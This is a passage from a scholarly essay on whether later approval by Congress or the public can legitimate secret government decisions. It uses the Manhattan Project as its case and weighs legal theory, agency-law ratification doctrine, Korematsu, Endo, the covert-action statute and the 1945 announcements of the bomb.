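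Private briefings might shorten the wait, since Gross lets elected representatives judge on the public's behalf. But the seven legislators briefed in 1944 could not have openly condemned the project, or sought a public vote on it, without breaking their promise of silence. They could advise and refuse to help fund it, which gave them some power, but much less than Jefferson's ward had.

Delay also weakens the penalty that is supposed to keep the official honest. In Jefferson's analogy, the guardian is still there to be told he did wrong when the ward comes of age. Roosevelt died almost four months before the public learned of the bomb project, so it could no longer penalize him.

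## The case that approval after the fact comes too late

Roosevelt died before anyone could judge him, but approval can come too late in other ways. Some legal theorists worry about how officials will behave once they expect to be forgiven. Some democratic theorists object that people who learn of a decision only afterward had no part in making it. The historian Garry Wills argues that Americans who accepted the bomb also accepted a secretive way of governing. These arguments rest on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

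### Officials who expect forgiveness

Gross's defense of later approval depends on officials being restrained by the risk that they won't get it. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), doubts that this risk would last. Gross had cited in support the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who accepted that officials might have to act illegally in an emergency and thought that those who did so in good faith should receive an act of indemnity. Dyzenhaus replies that if a government adopts this practice as a model, its officials will come, correctly, to expect an indemnity.

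This is a prediction about how legislatures behave, and the record is mixed. Congress took 29 years to repay Andrew Jackson's fine, so forgiveness is not always quick. But a legislature is least likely to punish people who have just helped win a war. An official who expects to be forgiven for everything if a weapon succeeds has a strong reason to make it work and little reason to consult anyone about it.

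Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, agrees with Gross, using a case in which other governments, rather than the public, judge the decision afterward. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield in April 2017, after a chemical attack on civilians, and struck three more sites with Britain and France a year later. Most international lawyers thought the strikes unlawful. Westbrook argues that the attacking governments knew that the UN Security Council would meet and that other states would have to comment, which gave them more reason to obey the law.

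However, the reactions suggest that such uncertainty can fade quickly. Ten states endorsed the first strike at the Security Council the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia condemned it as unlawful. The expectation of scrutiny may have affected how the governments planned the second operation. But anyone who remembered the response in 2017 had good reason to expect approval in 2018, as Dyzenhaus would predict.

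His other complaint fits the Manhattan Project more closely. He calls a space with no legal control over officials a black hole, and one with controls too weak to constrain them a grey hole. He thinks grey holes do more harm, because a few procedures make unchecked power look lawful. His main example is a detainee who gets a hearing but no real chance to contest his detention. The vote on "Expediting Production" was somewhat similar. Congress passed an appropriation and a subcommittee asked questions, but a member who wanted to object knew too little to say what he objected to.

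Dyzenhaus would rather have the legislature act first. He reads Dicey as preferring statutes that grant emergency powers in advance and let judges check that officials used them in a "spirit of legality." Such a statute would leave officials some arbitrary power, but only as much as people could accept. It is hard to see how this would have worked for the bomb, since a judge in 1943 could not have reviewed the project without learning what it was.

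The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a scheme that relies more on legislators. A declared emergency would lapse unless they approved it very soon and then renewed it at short intervals, by a larger majority each time. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that receive secret intelligence. The government would still take its first steps before legislators voted. Dyzenhaus is skeptical of this scheme too, because Ackerman relies on courts to enforce its outer limits after conceding that courts tend to defer to the government in emergencies.

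Dyzenhaus makes a good case against forgiveness that officials can count on, but approval may still have value when they cannot count on it. Madison, for example, refused to ratify what Andrew Jackson had done at New Orleans, and that refusal is hard to describe as a suspension of law.

McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, raises an objection that applies even when approval is uncertain. People whom officials have wronged want a court to say so publicly and finally. If society may later endorse what the court condemned, the judgment is worth less to them, even if they keep their damages. Captain Little's case suggests that this loss can be small, because Congress let the ruling against him stand. The ship's owner would have had a stronger complaint if Congress had declared the seizure lawful.

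### How an approved act becomes a precedent

Justice Robert Jackson was more concerned with the next emergency. He dissented in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American-born citizen, for remaining in his home area after General John DeWitt ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave. In his dissent, Jackson supported his "loaded weapon" warning with an example from the Court's own recent decisions.

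In 1943, in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the justices had upheld a night curfew on Japanese Americans. Jackson joined the decision, and the chief justice wrote that it covered only the curfew. That limit lasted about a year and a half, until the majority cited the decision in 1944 as a reason to uphold the exclusion order. By the majority's reasoning, because the army could keep these citizens at home after dark, it could also make them leave their homes. Jackson saw that the same reasoning might justify holding them in camps indefinitely. *A Commander's Power, A Civilian's Reason* (Barrett, 2005) records that he told his colleagues in conference that he would go no further than the curfew.

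On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also ruled in *Ex parte Endo* that the government had no authority to detain a citizen whose loyalty it accepted. After 2001 some scholars, including Cass Sunstein, read the two decisions together as a sensible rule that the executive may take away liberty only with clear support from Congress. Dyzenhaus thinks this reading made *Korematsu* respectable again and helped defend the Bush administration's detentions.

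Korematsu's conviction stood until 1983, when it was overturned because the evidence behind it was flawed, according to the Institute for Justice's *Korematsu v. United States (1944)*. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the *Korematsu* decision had no place in law. He was responding to Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had accused the majority of using the same logic to uphold a ban on travelers from certain mostly Muslim countries, according to ICAAD's *Korematsu v. United States, 323 U.S. 214 (1944)*.

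Jackson's warning depends on approval establishing a principle. Approval by judges does this because they give reasons that apply to later cases. This is much less true of a legislature that pays one officer's damages, and voters need not give reasons at all. Jackson did not extend his warning to legislatures or voters. He thought the main check on military leaders had to be "the political judgments of their contemporaries," along with the moral judgment of history. He also thought courts could never really test a claim of military necessity, because they had to take the commander's word for it. Barrett reads this part of the dissent as a call for courts to stay out of such cases altogether.

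Someone who wants the public to judge the bomb afterward can therefore cite Jackson in support, as long as nobody asks the courts to approve it. But politicians also argue from precedent, though more loosely than judges do, and a famous success is an attractive example for them to cite.

### Consent as a share in the decision

Even if forgiveness were rare and nobody ever cited the bomb as a precedent, a democrat could still object to approval after the fact. The objection assumes that the value of consent lies in people's influence over what is about to happen, and not merely in their attitude once it is done. If they are asked beforehand, they can refuse the money, attach a condition or ask for a different target. Once the decision is a *fait accompli*, they can praise it or blame someone for it, but they cannot change it and have little choice but to accept its results.

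The political scientist Robert Dahl gave reasons to think the influence would have been worth having. In 1953 he wrote that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Three decades later he gave a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. In it he argues against guardianship, the idea that a few people of superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and nuclear weapons seem to offer the best modern case for it, since few subjects are so technical or so dangerous.

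Dahl first answers that the central questions about these weapons are moral, such as when anyone may use them, against what targets, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He sees no reason to think the few people who make nuclear policy are better at such questions than anyone else, and he suspects their training may even dull their moral sense.

He also doubts their practical judgment. His example is the American decision to put several separately targeted warheads on one missile. Many critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads.

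Dahl then cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. People could choose a program that would certainly save 200 or one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain rescue, but when the same odds were worded differently, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl concludes that experts lose their advantage when a choice combines uncertain risks with competing values.

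The Interim Committee faced that kind of choice in the spring of 1945. Its members had to weigh the chance of a dud and the loss of surprise against the lives of people around a war plant. They knew far more about the weapon than Representative Engel did, but it is much less clear that they knew better how much those lives should count. Dahl's argument weakens the usual reason for not asking Congress or the public, though it does not show that either would have chosen differently.

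The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that it requires both Congress and the citizenry to test a decision to go to war, and that a weapon one leader can launch alone bypasses both. *The Floor of the World* (2014), an excerpt from the book, describes the president as in effect an elected monarch. Drawing on her work, Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that Congress formally declared war in five conflicts before the atomic bomb and in none since. The article adds that President Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons in 1954 and 1959.

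Citizens can test a conventional war because the government needs their help to fight it. As van Buuren explains in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), they can disrupt the war effort or refuse to enlist, whereas a nuclear strike needs only a few people and may be over in minutes. Like a conventional war, the Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce, and its workers could quit, but those who did not know its purpose could not refuse to build an atomic bomb.

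Scarry's argument is stronger against the later arsenal than against Hiroshima, because Congress had declared war on Japan in December 1941. A defender of Truman can say that Congress did its duty then and that the choice of weapons belonged to the commander in chief. Van Buuren partly answers this defense by arguing that legislators who vote money for an arsenal have not consented to any particular use of it. Similarly, members who voted for war in 1941 had hardly consented to destroying a city with a kind of weapon that did not yet exist.

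Van Buuren also points out that the people a nuclear weapon would hit have no say in the state that owns it. The residents of Hiroshima had none. But a vote in Congress in 1943 would also have excluded them, so this objection is about who gave consent rather than when they gave it.

### Could anyone have asked sooner?

An open debate in 1943 might have alerted Germany, because Congress could not have argued in public about uranium plants without revealing how seriously the United States took the idea of an atomic bomb. This objection succeeds against anyone who wanted such a debate.

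The reply does not justify how narrow the private briefings were. The seven legislators already knew the secret, so asking them about bombing cities or about postwar control would have told Germany nothing more. There was also time to ask them, since the project took more than three years. Van Buuren notes that extreme speed matters only for retaliation, and that in 1985 the United States expected to have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Justice Frank Murphy made a similar point about claims of urgency in *Korematsu*, observing that nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order.

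Another reply is that a country at war cannot make every decision collectively, so it must delegate some of them. Dahl would agree. He distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back, from authority permanently surrendered to guardians, which they can recover only by revolution. American officials who made nuclear policy were still subject to some political control, and he does not regard them as guardians in the full sense.

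By this standard, the wartime arrangement falls between the two. Congress never permanently gave up its authority, and after August 1945 it could take back control of atomic energy. Before then, most members could not take back this power because they did not know anyone was using it. Delegation justifies leaving the design of the bomb to physicists and the timing of a raid to generals, but it is a poor justification for decisions that the people supposedly delegating had never heard of.

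A third reply is that elections always judge past acts. Voters reward or dismiss governments for past wars, and nobody thinks that makes their votes illegitimate. Officials who expect to be judged may also act differently, so people can influence a decision before they hear of it. This is the best answer to the claim that later approval can't shape a decision, although Stimson and Groves seem to have seen Congress's future judgment mainly as something to manage.

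Approval after the fact works only if voters find out in time. Roosevelt won reelection in November 1944 while the atomic bomb project was still secret. Van Buuren cites a figure that American nuclear documents now take an average of 57 years to become public, and by then voters can no longer hold most of the responsible officials accountable. Chesterman's objection that no single issue decides an election applies even when voters are well informed. Dahl devoted the first part of a Tanner Lecture to the "myth of the mandate," the belief that a winning candidate has received the voters' instructions on policy.

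Even after these replies, the argument from self-government applies to more cases than Dyzenhaus's does. Even if the public approves a decision carefully, and might well have refused, its approval cannot give people a part in a decision that has already been made. They can still endorse the decision, excuse it or punish someone for it, so the argument does not imply that their judgment is worthless, only that it differs from authorizing the decision beforehand.

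The argument is also weak against approval of things still under way. By the autumn of 1945 nobody could undo the bombing of Hiroshima, but Americans could still decide whether to make more bombs and who should control them. They can still reopen some of these questions. In November 2017, for the first time in more than forty years, a congressional committee considered limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons, according to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*. Members had introduced bills that year to require a declaration of war before any first use. But the long gap suggests that people seldom use the chance to reconsider.

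### Approving a way of governing

In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argues that the Manhattan Project became the model for the modern presidency. The project had hidden money, a large secret workforce and officials who decided for themselves what Congress needed to know. After the war, the president kept personal control of the weapon, and the need to be ready at any moment made the wartime arrangement permanent. Intelligence agencies and covert operations then developed along the same lines. If Wills is right, people who cheered the bomb in August 1945 were also accepting a way of governing that nobody had described to them.

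The strongest evidence is on secrecy. American officials came to treat information about nuclear weapons as "born secret," meaning it was classified from the moment anyone thought of it, even if it came from open sources. Van Buuren, citing Wills among others, describes how this grew into a system of secrecy that reached well beyond nuclear weapons. Officials used it to keep designs from foreign governments, but also to understate the cost of the arsenal and deny accidents.

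The claim about presidential power as a whole is harder to defend, because presidents had much of that power before the bomb, as Lincoln's measures of 1861 show. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter, whom Dyzenhaus quotes, wrote that in national emergencies "the facts have always been with" Locke. Barrett notes that Justice Jackson spent the decade before *Korematsu* watching executive power closely and often exercising it, and came to think it almost unstoppable.

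Other causes of the modern presidency came after the Manhattan Project. The usual argument for letting one person launch nuclear weapons is that ballistic missiles leave only minutes to respond, but no such missiles could reach the United States in 1945. Britain, France and Sweden also hid their nuclear programs from their voters. Van Buuren attributes this partly to American pressure, which supports Wills's thesis, but also to the security risks of any nuclear program and to political choices at home. The Manhattan Project probably made secret government easier to imagine and fund, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the modern presidency. The reply that there were other causes therefore largely succeeds against the broad version of Wills's thesis.

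A narrower version of Wills's argument survives. The argument needs the premise that approving a result also approves the method that produced it. This isn't generally true, since a person can be glad of an inheritance without approving of how their grandfather made the money. It is closer to true when the people approving the result could forbid the method but say nothing about it, because the next official can reasonably take their silence as permission. Congress could have approved the bomb without approving how Groves paid for it, by thanking him and also barring every department from hiding another such program under a heading like "Expediting Production."

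## The case that later approval counts only on certain conditions

Lawyers faced the problem of approving a result without approving the method long before the atomic bomb. When agents exceed the instructions of the owners or merchants they act for, courts have to decide whether later approval counts. They hold that it can have the same effect as prior permission, but only on certain conditions. This position falls between Jefferson's confidence in later approval and the democrat's rejection of it.

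People who take this middle view of secret wartime decisions do not object to Jefferson's guardian buying land with his ward's money and seeking approval later. They think whether that approval counts depends on what the guardian told the ward about the land.

### The rule for agents

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. The standard summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* gives the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another," with the same effect as if the agent had been authorized all along.

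Deborah DeMott, a Duke law professor, was the Restatement's reporter, or chief drafter. In *Ratification*, she traces the rules to two concerns that sometimes conflict. The approval must express the principal's real consent, and it must not be unfair to the outsider the agent dealt with.

Real consent requires knowing all the material facts, meaning those that could change a reasonable person's decision to approve. Under the California Civil Code's *Ratification rescinded*, a principal who approved with imperfect knowledge of those facts may withdraw the approval. By the same reasoning, a country that approved a secret program based on a partial account could reconsider once the archives opened.

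The Restatement protects principals who did not realize that they lacked the facts, but a principal who knows that he lacks them and approves anyway takes the risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes a similar exception in the rules on consent to an agent's disloyalty, under which an agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated he does not wish to know. Appropriators who knew that the War Department was hiding something, and agreed not to ask, come close to this exception. Engel does not, because he asked, and neither do the many members who did not know that there was a secret.

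The approval must also be specific. DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar keeps for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had approved the settlement by taking this money. The appeals court would not treat that as clear ratification, since nothing the client signed indicated that he was approving the settlement.

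Silence is usually weak evidence of approval. According to DeMott, a principal who knows every fact and says nothing has not yet consented, although courts may infer consent from past dealings or from his keeping the benefit. South African courts infer consent only when his conduct has no other reasonable explanation.

Keeping the benefit is even weaker evidence of approval if the principal could not have returned it. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled that a principal does not ratify an unauthorized purchase merely by profiting from the property if he had already resold it when he learned the truth and could no longer undo the deal. Americans in August 1945 were in much the same position, because if the bomb had brought them an earlier peace, they could hardly have returned that benefit.

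Under a rule cited in California's civil jury instructions (CACI), a principal must also accept the whole transaction or none of it, and cannot keep only the benefits. DeMott adds that whoever ratifies a contract becomes answerable for any false statements the agent made to get it. This gives some support to Wills's view that people who accepted the bomb accepted the methods behind it.

But the rule against splitting exists to protect outsiders, and principals have more freedom with their own agents. In France and Belgium, a principal can ratify a deal and expressly reserve the right to sue the agent who made it. American courts do not release the agent from liability if the principal approved only to avoid a loss. By May 1945, when the five House members toured Oak Ridge, cutting off the money would have wasted most of what the government had already spent. Congress could have voted to continue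 the project to avoid that loss and still disciplined the officials who had hidden it.

Approval can come too late. Suppose an agent sells his employer's house without permission and it burns down a week later. The employer cannot then approve the sale to make the buyer bear the loss. Under the Restatement's section on timing, which DeMott quotes in part, approval has no effect once it would have "adverse and inequitable effects on the rights of third parties." That happens if the third party has already withdrawn, if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to bind him, or if a date that determined someone's rights has passed.

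DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding. Congress and the public had this advantage when they judged the bomb, since they knew that it had worked and that Japan had surrendered. A legislator in 1943 would have had to decide without knowing whether it would work, so approval after the surrender is poor evidence that the same people would have approved the project beforehand.

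The California Civil Code's *Unauthorized act made retroactively valid to prejudice of third persons* also forbids ratification where it would harm outsiders who have not consented. Rules of this kind mainly protect legal rights that people already hold, such as a buyer's title to land. They do not stop a principal from approving an agent's wrongful act, so this rule does not by itself make the bombing of Hiroshima impossible to ratify.

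Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, a principal who makes "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve an agent's acts with full knowledge is liable for them. DeMott observes that in the United States the people who argue that ratification occurred are almost always outsiders, typically because they want to hold an employer responsible. By analogy, ratifying the bombing would involve much more than being pleased with the outcome, because the public would take on responsibility for what happened to the people of Hiroshima.

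### Congress as principal: the Philippine duties

The U.S. Supreme Court applied these rules to Congress in *United States v. Heinszen & Company* (1907), a dispute over customs duties. In July 1898 President McKinley ordered the army to collect duties in the Philippines, which American forces then controlled. He had the power to do so until the United States ratified its peace treaty with Spain in April 1899. After that, only Congress could tax goods arriving from the United States. The authorities kept collecting these duties anyway, and Congress did not enact its own tariff until March 1902.

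Importers sued to recover what they had paid in between, and in 1905 the Court ruled for them. The government had argued that a law of July 1902 ratified the duties, but the justices found its wording too ambiguous. They reached the same conclusion on 28 May 1906, after a rehearing. The next month Congress passed a law declaring the duties "legalized and ratified" as fully as if an earlier act had "specifically authorized and directed" them.

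Heinszen & Company, another importer, had already sued. The Court of Claims ruled for the company because it found that Congress had no power to pass the new law, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Edward White considered it elementary that a principal may ratify whatever he could have authorized, "when rights of third persons have not intervened." The same rule applied to Congress, which could have authorized the duties in 1899 and so could approve them in 1906, much as it had approved Lincoln's military measures in 1861.

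The company objected that the money was rightfully its own and that it had sued before Congress acted. White answered that its claim to a refund had been subject to Congress's power to ratify from the moment officials collected the duties. He reasoned that ratification is needed only when an officer lacked authority, so that lack of authority could not defeat the power to ratify.

His logic is sound, but it leaves outsiders with little protection. Other importers had just won on the same facts, so the company had a good claim until Congress extinguished it. Two justices dissented without giving reasons. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result only because he read the 1906 law as withdrawing the government's consent to be sued.

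Still, Congress met most of the conditions. Nobody had hidden the duties, and only the law that named them worked. Congress also had a real choice, because it could have done nothing and let the importers recover their money. By this standard, it could have cured any defect in the early funding of the Manhattan Project, which officials drew from appropriations made for other purposes. A sentence like the one of 1906 would have been enough if the members voting for it had known what it covered.

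### Paying for a program without approving it

In 1944 Congress funded the atomic bomb under a heading that did not mention it. That year it also funded the camps that held Japanese Americans, without mentioning the rules that kept loyal citizens there. The camp appropriation soon came before the Supreme Court.

The army had removed Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen, from Sacramento in May 1942. A civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority, held her in camps in California and then Utah. It conceded that she was loyal and cleared her for leave in August 1943, but she needed a further permit to go. The permit depended on factors such as an approved job or means of support, and the Authority would not issue one if "community sentiment" at her destination was unfavorable.

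The government argued that Congress had ratified this system by funding the Authority in July 1943 and June 1944. The Authority's procedures had appeared in reports to Congress and in hearings, and members had discussed the leave program on the House floor.

In footnote 24 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (18 December 1944), Justice William O. Douglas rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the detention of loyal citizens by funding the agency that held them. He accepted that Congress can ratify anything it could have authorized, including through an appropriation. But the bill had to show plainly that Congress meant to grant "the precise authority" the agency claimed. Congress had voted a lump sum for the whole agency and earmarked nothing for detaining loyal citizens. Douglas thought members could pay for the evacuees' care without approving every part of the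 program.

Justice Owen Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but thought this reasoning was an evasion. Congress had received reports, testimony and "the full details of the procedure," and had then funded the program. He accused the majority of inventing a requirement that a bill contain a separate item for each part of a program. He thought Congress had ratified the detention, so the Court had to decide whether it was constitutional, and he had no doubt that it was not.

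Roberts was right that Congress had the information, but Douglas had the better view of what its vote meant, because a member who wanted to feed the evacuees but opposed the permits could not express that in a vote on a lump sum. Roberts's complaint still exposes a weakness in the majority's approach, which is that by finding that Congress had approved nothing, the justices avoided ruling on whether it could have.

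The bomb appropriation fails both men's tests. Douglas would have required it to show a purpose to approve an atomic weapon, and "Expediting Production" showed none. Roberts would have inferred approval from members' knowledge, but only seven of them had heard what the money was for, and no public report or hearing had described the project.

Douglas read the appropriation narrowly because a citizen's liberty was at stake, so a court might have read an appropriation for a weapon more generously. It could well have accepted the 1944 vote as authority to spend the sums in the bill. But the vote still would not have ratified the 1942 decision to build the bomb, and it could not have ratified the decision to use the bomb on cities, because nobody had made that decision yet.

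### How strictly courts apply the conditions

Judges have since spelled out the conditions more fully, and have sometimes applied them loosely. In 2016 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a union election at Advanced Disposal, a waste company whose workers had voted 60 to 58 to unionize, with one vote contested. A national board had appointed Dennis Walsh, the labor official responsible for the election, when it had too few valid members to do so. In July 2014 a properly constituted board approved his selection, and twelve days later Walsh approved all his own earlier actions.

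The court held that whoever ratifies a decision must still have the power to make it, must know fully what it was, and must reach a "detached and considered" judgment on it. The first requirement came from a 1994 Supreme Court case in which the Solicitor General, who represents the government before that court, had authorized an appeal after the filing deadline. His approval came too late because he could no longer have started the appeal himself. Later courts have taken this to mean that the person ratifying must be able to reconsider the original decision.

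Walsh's bare, blanket affirmation did not mention the Advanced Disposal election. The court still accepted it, because judges presume that officials acted properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and because Walsh had also filed a later complaint that made sense only if the election was valid.

Schiff (2021), in *Neither Safe, Nor Legal, Nor Rare*, argues that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has accepted ratifications that the traditional law of agency would not allow. According to Poon (2023), in *Ratification of Rules as Retroactive Rulemaking*, these cases usually begin when someone challenges the act of an improperly appointed official. A properly appointed official then approves the act, and the court never decides whether the first official's appointment was lawful. Poon is hardly neutral, having worked with Schiff and others on the losing side of such a case, but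 the Third Circuit's treatment of Walsh suggests that the complaint about leniency is fair.

Schiff would prefer to abandon the doctrine. If it stays, he would have courts accept a ratification only if it follows the important procedures required for the original act. The same rule makes sense in politics. If a decision needed a vote of Congress beforehand, only a vote of Congress should ratify it afterward, even if many members have praised it in speeches.

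### A statute that refuses ratification

Congress has barred the president from approving covert actions after the fact. Covert actions are operations abroad in which the government means to conceal its own role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine beforehand that an operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must be in writing unless the United States has to act immediately.

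A president who approves a covert action before the finding is written has at most 48 hours after the decision to put it in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The approval itself must still come before the action, because a finding may not "authorize or sanction" any part of a covert action that has already occurred.

This rule came out of the Iran-Contra affair. In November 1985 the CIA, acting without a finding, helped ship missiles from Israel to Iran as part of a secret effort to free American hostages in Lebanon. On 5 December President Reagan signed a finding that purported to ratify what officials had already done and directed the head of the CIA not to tell Congress. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, destroyed the document in November 1986, as the affair was becoming public, and later testified that it would have been politically embarrassing.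 Congress enacted the present law in 1991, according to the source note to the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (2010).

The 1985 finding might have passed some of the tests for agents. Reagan had at least been told something about the shipment, and the document referred specifically to that effort. But the executive branch was approving its own conduct in secret, so nobody with a reason to object could. Walsh also approved his own conduct, but openly, and Advanced Disposal could take him to court.

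The statute stops the president from approving an unauthorized operation afterward. This is a good rule because requiring a finding cannot restrain officials who expect to get one later. The statute does not prevent Congress from passing a law to approve the operation afterward.

The rule would not have governed the Manhattan Project, because weapons programs are not covert actions. If it had, Roosevelt would have met the requirement for a finding, since he approved the project before the army began building. But he would have broken the requirement to report to the intelligence committees before an operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. The War Department briefed about that many legislators in 1944, two years after Roosevelt's decision.

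### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A principal is usually one person or one company, whereas a public consists of millions of people who disagree. Company law offers a closer parallel, because shareholders can vote to excuse a director's disloyalty. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* gives the conditions as full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent." But shareholders chose to invest and can sell their shares, while most citizens never chose their country and cannot easily leave it.

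Democracies treat a vote as everyone's decision if everyone had a fair chance to influence it. By the same standard, a majority can ratify a secret act on everyone's behalf only if the minority had the facts and was free to argue against it before the vote.

The public also changes over time. Under American law, a principal can ratify an act only if the principal existed when the agent acted. By that rule, people born after 1945 could not individually ratify the bombing of Hiroshima, although their nation could. No one can ratify an act that was not done in their name, so other governments could praise or condemn the bombing but not ratify it.

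A more basic difference is that courts decide whether an act is legally valid, which does not settle whether it was legitimate. The government's lawyers in the Philippine case told the Supreme Court that the issue was "a question of constitutional power, not of expediency or even fairness." The ruling determined who kept the money, but someone could accept it as good law and still think Congress had treated the importers shabbily.

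Courts also treat a valid ratification as though the authority had existed from the start. This fiction is useful for settling legal claims, but it does not answer the objection from self-government. Defenders of the middle view can therefore claim only that, when the conditions are met, the public has adopted the decision and shares responsibility for it, even though it took no part in making it.

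### Five tests

The conditions can be stated as five questions about any later approval of a secret decision. "Judges" here means the people asked to approve, whether legislators or voters.

1. Did the judges know the material facts? If they approved on a partial account, they may withdraw their approval when they learn the rest.

2. Did they approve this act in particular? Voting a lump sum for a department is not enough, and neither is gratitude for a victory.

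3. Was a real choice left? In 1906 Congress could still have let the importers recover their money. If the judges can no longer change any of the main results, they can express an opinion of the decision but cannot make it again.

4. Could refusal have had consequences? An agent whose principal refuses to ratify may have to answer for the act himself. Even when nobody can undo a decision, a refusal might end a program, cost officials their posts or oblige the government to pay compensation. If nothing at all would follow from a refusal, officials have no reason to fear one.

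5. Were those who bore the harm, and those who would judge, still able to speak? Endo brought her case from inside a camp. People whom a secret act has killed cannot bring one, and legislators who have promised silence cannot openly judge it.

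## How much Congress and the public knew when they judged the bomb

A huge majority of Americans approved of the atomic bomb in August 1945, but the value of their approval depends on which material facts they knew at the time. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, they knew that the government had spent two billion dollars to build the bomb. Over the next year they learned what it had done to its victims. Much of the evidence about why officials had used it stayed secret longer, some of it for decades.

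### The announcements

Project officials began planning their publicity in early 1944. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, they prepared press releases and a history of the project. They accepted that the public had a legitimate need to know something, and thought releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret.

At 11 a.m. on 6 August, the acting White House press secretary, Eben Ayers, handed out a statement of about 1,160 words. Truman was still at sea, returning from the Allied conference at Potsdam (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"*, 2006). Arthur Page, a vice president of AT&T and an old friend of Stimson's, was the statement's main author and wrote it at the Interim Committee's request. Wellerstein (2018), in *A "purely military" target?*, found that Truman saw the final text and changed nothing.

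Truman (1945), in *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, gave the project's cost and the number of people who had worked on it. He declined to reveal how the bombs were made, and promised to ask Congress to consider a commission to control atomic power. The release gave less information about the target. It survives with two different opening sentences, one of which, in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima* (Truman, 1945), describes Hiroshima as "an important Japanese Army base." Wellerstein observes that nobody could have told from the announcement whether Hiroshima was a city.

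On the evening of 9 August, hours after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman told radio listeners that "the first atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, a military base." He explained that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. Hiroshima was a major city with a military base in it, and Wellerstein notes that fewer than 10 percent of the casualties were military.

Newspaper readers were already better informed. The New York Herald Tribune reported on 8 August that the bomb had destroyed 60 percent of Hiroshima. The next day the Boston Globe put the dead at 200,000, which was too high because the paper assumed that the same share of the population had died.

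Congress was out of session, so Truman's staff had planned a radio address instead of a speech to its members. Engel had at least heard rumors. In the February 1945 letter that annoyed Patterson, he told Stimson that the job was said to involve "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. The rumors were roughly right, but Engel had no way to confirm them, and he called such stories fantastic in the letter, which Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

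The technical history, by the physicist Henry Smyth, came out on 12 August. Ten days earlier, British representatives were still strongly resisting publication, and Truman settled the matter only after both bombings. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and can discharge it wisely only if they are informed. In the foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more information and warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained it without permission. The book covered uranium separation at length but left out how officials had chosen a city to destroy.

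### Facts withheld or disputed

The records on targets contradict Truman's claim, in his radio address, that the government chose Hiroshima to spare civilians. At its first meeting, in April 1945, the committee that chose the targets asked for "large urban areas of not less than 3 miles in diameter," as documents on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog show. In May its members agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast would damage, so that the bomb would not be wasted if it missed. They ranked Kyoto first, partly because they thought its educated residents would better appreciate the weapon. A citizen who had read those minutes could hardly have believed Truman's claim.

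Officials at first said nothing about radiation sickness, and some of them may not have expected it. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* refers to "belated top-level awareness" of radiation effects. Ignorance stopped being an excuse in late August, when reports reached Washington that survivors were dying of a strange illness. Groves suspected propaganda. In September the Army took reporters to the New Mexico test site to show them how little radiation remained there. One of them, William Laurence of The New York Times, who had written for the project during the war, dismissed the Japanese accounts. In November Groves told a Senate committee that, according to doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die."

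*The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* (Drollette, 2026) describes these efforts as a campaign to co-opt the press and downplay the human toll. Groves may have believed part of what he told the senators, but they were misinformed either way.

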